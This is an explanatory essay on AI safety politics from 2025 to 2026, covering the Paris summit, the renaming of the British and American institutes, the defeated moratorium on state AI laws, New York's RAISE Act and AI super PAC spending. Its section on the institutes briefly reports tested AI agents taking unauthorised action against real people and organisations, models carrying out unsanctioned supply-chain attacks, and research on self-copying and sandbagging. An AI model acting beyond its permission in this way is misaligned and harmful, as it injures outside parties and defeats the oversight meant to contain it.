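His best-known line was that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." It came in a passage about power plants and chip factories, and most of the regulations he attacked had little to do with catastrophic risk. He criticized the EU's Digital Services Act for how it polices misinformation, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, for what it costs small firms.

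Near the end he qualified the line, saying that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He did not discuss the possibility that developers might lose control of AI, which had been one of the main subjects at Bletchley.

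Vance argued that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often already had "an incumbent advantage in the market", and that governments should ask whom a safety rule would benefit when a "massive incumbent" requested it. This suspicion had some basis, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress in May 2023 to license powerful models. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, which spared nearly every startup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the biggest technology companies had consistently fought such rules in public and were even more hostile in private.

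Anthropic fits Vance's description better, since it came round to SB 1047 and in 2026 asked Congress for a much stricter federal law, but in February 2025 it was a young company competing with Google and Microsoft. Vance was mostly wrong about who had wanted safety legislation in California, though his question is a good one to ask of any lobbyist. Tasioulas and colleagues accepted his point about incumbents more readily but doubted that he would act on it. They noted that Vance had once called for breaking up Google, but that the administration's new competition regulator was signaling a retreat from aggressive enforcement.

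### Reactions to the summit

Supporters of Vance's speech considered it an overdue correction. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, praised the speech for rejecting precautionary regulation. It argued, partly on strategic grounds, that if rules weaken Western technology companies, authoritarian states will fill the gap, and free speech and privacy will suffer as well as growth. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and took the renaming of the British institute as a sign that other countries agreed. He then applied Vance's case against European regulation to American states considering similar laws.

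The Oxford academics welcomed the declaration's shift from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Unlike Vance, they wanted shared international regulation, and they thought the democracies had failed to agree on any. Some critics of the AI safety cause therefore wanted more regulation, aimed at different harms.

In a statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei also called the summit a "missed opportunity", but for quite different reasons. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks (including models that act on their own) and on economic disruption. He also wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration, called such vague pledges "a step backwards",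 according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*.

Zvi Mowshowitz responded most angrily, saying he thought the summit had coordinated governments against safety. He called the change more than a vibe shift and blamed it on Trump's return and DeepSeek, but he did not think it was permanent. He approved of Britain's refusal to sign. He predicted that any government action would probably follow a crisis and be badly thought out. The first part of that prediction held up when the White House turned back towards oversight in 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents.

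### Two new names

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to study | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; also risks from the models themselves | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons; backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI |
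| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Advancing "the science of AI safety" as a mission |
| Added | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Comparing American and foreign AI; resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |

Kyle said in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with a new team and a list of excluded subjects, although the institute's earlier tests had concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous agents. The criminal misuse team's first concerns included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

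Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through separate programs. He said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that Britain must not ignore them. The press release had left out the danger from the models themselves, but the letter suggests that loss of control remained part of the institute's work.

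The American change went further. In March 2025, the institute's parent agency, NIST, told scientists who worked with it to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to regulate anyone, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

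The tasks listed below Lutnick's quotation were far less dramatic. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangerous abilities. The statement limited these tests to "demonstrable risks", which favors dangers that testers can already measure over those that only later models might pose. The statement did not mention loss of control.

### The institutes' work through 2026

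Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argued that Britain had turned away from AI safety to align itself with Washington. This fairly describes British diplomacy in early 2025, but not the work of the institute, AISI. Its publications include a test from April 2025 of whether models can copy themselves without human help, and work from that December on detecting models that deliberately perform badly in tests. By February 2026, its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, had £27 million from a coalition of funders and had chosen 60 projects. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) described the institute's methods for testing alignment in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and applied them to four frontier models.

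The institute also studied questions beyond security in the narrow sense, such as whether chatbots misinform voters and how much AI models flatter their users. By 2026 it was using the word "safety" again. It announced a partnership with Microsoft on "frontier AI safety" in May, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on "advanced AI safety and security".

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an alignment failure during a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability. On July 28, 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during the test. Some of the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters.

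In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. In October the institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack in the July incident. The incident supports Kyle's decision to keep risks from the models themselves within the institute's remit, but it also showed that the institute's containment was weak. By October the institute had tightened the security of its tests and acknowledged that more work remained.

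CAISI gained more access to models than its predecessor had under Biden. The old institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards weakened or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do once its safeguards are broken. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

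The institutes kept working together after the renaming. They had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, finding that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability.

CAISI's independence and openness look much worse. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an October report by The Information. The administration was also planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, and had by then given the center a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently begun asking the center's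 staff to report there informally. ABC News' version of the same story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called the center a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Some results still appeared through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Closer ties to the White House could also help the center's warnings reach people who can act on them. But outsiders can't check findings they never see, and staff who answer to political officials may hesitate to report bad news about a favored company.

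In June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can rename or reorganize the center as it likes, and the current one did so twice in about 16 months.

### Leicht's argument about changing the word

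Three days after the British renaming, the policy analyst Anton Leicht told safety advocates in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that a new name would not save them. He argued that their successes in 2023 had depended on being the first experts to explain AI to politicians such as Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and anyone could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

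Leicht thought the movement lacked all three of the usual ways to make politicians act. Voters told pollsters that they supported safety rules but did not rank the issue among their priorities. No party had adopted the issue. Its association with Democrats hurt it when they lost, but was too weak for them to fight for it. The third way was quiet bipartisan lawmaking, which works best for measures that have few political drawbacks and that neither party gains by attacking. Safety policy seemed to have serious drawbacks, because it clashed with deregulation and raised fears of losing to China.

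Leicht therefore warned against renaming AI safety "AI security" while presenting the same agenda. He wrote that opponents would notice, and that advocates would need a better explanation than "security sounds great to Republicans". They would first have to give up some of their demands. He also warned that easy victories in state legislatures might tie the movement to unpopular laws. Some advocates did not want to adapt. In a discussion of *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a reply to Leicht, one participant granted that preventing AI from killing everyone might be an "unsexy" goal but said it was still the one that mattered.

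The British institute is the best evidence against Leicht. It gave up little beyond its work on bias and free speech, relabeled the rest as security, and expanded its research on loss of control. But it already had a budget, staff and the government's support, whereas Leicht was writing about people trying to win new policies. He was closer to the truth on that question, because the new name protected an existing program but added no legal powers. Kyle said at the time of the Paris summit that Britain would legislate to make companies hand over models for testing, and Twycross was still promising an AI law in July 2025. Yet that September the institute described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

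CAISI's history supports Leicht's argument more directly. When the institute was renamed, its agenda shifted towards competition with China and risks that testers could demonstrate, and an administration hostile to "AI safety" was then willing to expand its testing. Leicht was too pessimistic about the states, since California enacted SB 53 seven months after his essay. He recognized that an accident could change the politics, but thought it reckless for a movement to wait for one, because the first serious accident might be a catastrophe.

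### The G7 and India

International statements continued to put little emphasis on safety for the rest of 2025. In June, the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in Alberta, Canada, and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the word "safety" does not appear in it. Counting words is a crude test, as the British institute's record shows, but it is more informative for a joint statement, which consists of little besides its wording.

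India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, again leaving "safety" out of the name. After Paris, some European officials had told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against steering the Indian meeting back to Bletchley's goals. He expected that combining extreme risks with development and inclusion would produce weak results on all of them. He recommended separate talks among governments with technical expertise, which the United States might find less threatening.

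The national testing institutes formed an international network in 2024, with "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. By February 2026 its name had changed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met shortly before the Indian summit to work out where they agreed on how to test AI systems, and they met again in Seoul in July to continue work on common testing practices.

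## The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Trump had already removed the only federal reporting requirement for frontier developers, and California had not yet enacted SB 53, so the ban would have blocked the most likely remaining source of binding safety rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. Most of the senators who spoke against it were worried about things other than catastrophic risk, so the margin is weaker evidence against a vibe shift than it appears.

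### A ban inside a budget bill

The House passed the ban on May 22, 2025, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main package of tax cuts and spending changes. The vote was 215 to 214, with one member voting "present". The ban would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known the provision was in the bill and would have voted no, which could have defeated the whole package.

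Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision in such a bill that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or only an incidental one, and it takes 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks the rule. An outright ban on enforcing state laws was easy to challenge on those grounds.

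Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal money. His version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which helps states extend internet service, and required states that wanted a share to suspend their AI laws. Cruz said a state that refused would give up only the new money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. Her office says in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that revised language released on June 25 still put the program's full $42 billion at risk. If so, a state with half-finished broadband projects would have had little choice but to suspend its AI laws.

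### The arguments over the moratorium

Supporters of the ban argued that AI developers sell the same product across the country, so 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow and the strictest state could end up setting policy for everyone. A startup may not be able to afford the lawyers a large company would hire to comply. Supporters also cited the AI race as a reason to block state laws. As a precedent, Cruz pointed to a 1998 law that temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. That law blocked only a few kinds of tax, while the moratorium would have suspended laws on many unrelated subjects.

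The patchwork argument is stronger for some laws than for others. A small company that sells hiring software in 30 states could face 30 different definitions of discrimination. But laws about frontier models mostly apply to a handful of rich companies, so the argument about startups has little relevance to those laws.

Opponents mainly complained that Congress offered nothing to replace the state laws. A ten-year ban would also have reduced the pressure on Congress to write federal rules, since the industry would already have had what it wanted. Cantwell listed state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children's safety and about musicians, whose voices and likenesses her state had protected from AI imitation in 2024. Many conservatives also objected on principle to the federal government overriding the states.

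Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, it included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that unions, civil rights groups and religious organizations also objected.

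### The compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

On June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the proposed ban to five years. Their version exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that a company could use this phrase to challenge almost any law the exemptions were meant to protect.

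Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy before blocking the states' laws. She and Cantwell then proposed removing the whole provision. Early on July 1, every senator except Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to remove it.

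The 99 votes for removal overstate the opposition to preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for removal, only four Republicans had to join them. Blackburn had already done so, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had publicly opposed the ban for weeks. After the deal collapsed, Cruz himself urged the Senate to remove the provision, according to Hendrix. Republicans who had been willing to accept the moratorium the day before then had nothing to gain by defending it.

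The moratorium's defeat shows even less about support for AI safety. Neither Blackburn's statement nor Cantwell's mentions mass-casualty attacks or loss of control. Greene came closer when she warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Outside Congress, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued more fully in a June *New York Times* essay that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt because AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and he asked for a federal transparency standard instead. People who feared catastrophe were therefore a small part of the winning coalition.

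The practical result still mattered a great deal to them, because the House's ban would have covered SB 53.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, Republican leaders again circulated language to block states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. This route avoided the Byrd rule but again required 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore Democratic support. The final bill text, published in early December, did not include preemption.

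Trump then acted without Congress. In the executive order he signed on December 11, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and complained of "50 discordant State ones". A president cannot cancel a state law by order, because only the Constitution, an act of Congress, a treaty or a regulation that Congress has authorized can override it. Trump instead told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

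| Means of pressure | What Trump ordered | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | The department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| List of "onerous" laws | Commerce to publish it within 90 days, by March 11 | Still unpublished in late April |
| Broadband money | States on the list to lose BEAD funds not needed for building networks | No sign by June that the government had withheld money |
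| Other federal grants | Agencies to consider giving grants only to states that do not pass or enforce such laws | No sign by June that the government had withheld money |
| Federal disclosure standard | The Federal Communications Commission to consider one that overrides state laws | The deadline depends on when Commerce publishes its list |

Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes AI models change "truthful outputs".

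The order could affect frontier safety laws as well as laws on bias. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, and a requirement to publish a safety plan is a form of compulsory disclosure. He also told his advisers to draft legislation preempting state AI laws, with exemptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but not for catastrophic risk. The exemptions applied only to that legislation and did not bind the Justice Department's task force.

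### Colorado and the courts

In its first case, the federal government challenged a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as lending, university admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. Government lawyers argued that the law violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while excusing discrimination meant to promote diversity.

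Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described the Justice Department's intervention in xAI's lawsuit as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since Trump's order. But the case is only loosely connected to the order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's announcement did not mention the task force and that its complaint did not discuss effects on other states, the basis of one of the order's main legal theories. An equal-protection argument would be of little use against SB 53, which has no rules about race or sex.

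Colorado replaced the law in May with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system helps decide matters such as jobs or loans, and let them request human review where that is commercially reasonable. The lawsuit over the remaining provisions was still going on in October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that federal officials kept using the old law as an example after Colorado had repealed it, singling it out in a July 2026 proposal against state AI laws.

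States have done well so far in two other suits that xAI brought without federal help:

- In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on technology that generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban on September 4, 2026, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported. xAI has appealed.
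- In California, a district court refused to block a law requiring companies to disclose what they use to train their models. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the state defended the ruling in mid-2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

Both are early rulings on whether to suspend a law during a lawsuit, and neither settles whether a state can regulate frontier models that companies develop elsewhere. The California appeal is more relevant to AI safety, because a broad ruling against compulsory disclosure could also threaten the transparency rules in SB 53.

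### New York's RAISE Act

New York acted without waiting for the courts. Its legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while the Senate was debating the moratorium. That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have barred companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

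Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act about a week after Trump's order, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The rewrite lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on risky releases. These changes made the act weaker, but they also undercut the patchwork argument, since a company that complies with California's law already does much of what New York's requires.

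The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large frontier developers must register with the state by then. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act. The unit will also investigate harms from AI and help write policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

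In 2026, Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a frontier AI bill that went further than either state in one respect, by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. In ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said of Trump's threats, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." By October, Addicting Info listed Illinois with California and New York as states that had passed laws aimed at the largest developers.

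ABC News also reported that legislators across the country, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. They had mostly abandoned broad laws for narrower ones on subjects such as chatbots for children. The threat of federal action may have encouraged some of this shift, but governors had already vetoed or weakened broad bills before Trump signed the order.

### Preemption bills in 2026

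The proposals in Congress changed more than the administration's position did. In 2025, Republicans had asked states to give up their laws without any federal safety rules to replace them. On June 4, 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

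ABC News described "withering criticism" of the draft from leading members of both parties. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, Florida Republican Scott Franklin and three other cosponsors. The bill came out of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. The sponsors wanted uniform standards partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Supporters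 of the moratorium had made the same argument, but this bill would replace state rules with federal ones that are stricter than SB 53 on audits.

None of this had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

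### What voters wanted

National polls suggest that the public did not turn against AI regulation. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21 percent said too far. In April and May 2025, as the House was preparing the moratorium, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, surveyed 3,128 adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security" even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

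Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried mainly about stolen passwords could have given the same answer as someone worried about extinction. Gallup also did not ask whether Congress or the states should write the rules, and in the polls on SB 1047, answers to that question had depended heavily on wording.

Neither result shows that people would choose a candidate because of AI, which is the weakness Leicht had seen in such polls. By late 2026 AI had become a more powerful political issue, but largely because of data centers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes opposition to data centers as one of the forces behind the Democrats' victory in the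 congressional elections. People who dislike a data center for its noise or electricity use may vote with AI safety advocates without sharing their fears.

### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wanted light regulation and a national standard that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. Public First, which Anthropic backed, wanted stronger safeguards. Amodei personally gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

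According to the count Stan cited, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. More than a quarter of it went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge put the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown state legislators that writing an AI law could draw millions of dollars in spending against them, but it had not won the seat for its own side.

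After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs put $4.8 million behind the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

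*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. This is weak evidence that people voted for AI regulation. The total includes cryptocurrency, a separate industry with its own aims, and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network had supported them, so a general swing to the Democrats explains much of the result. The losses are better evidence that money could not protect the AI industry from that swing. Sam Altman had reached a similar conclusion in October, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
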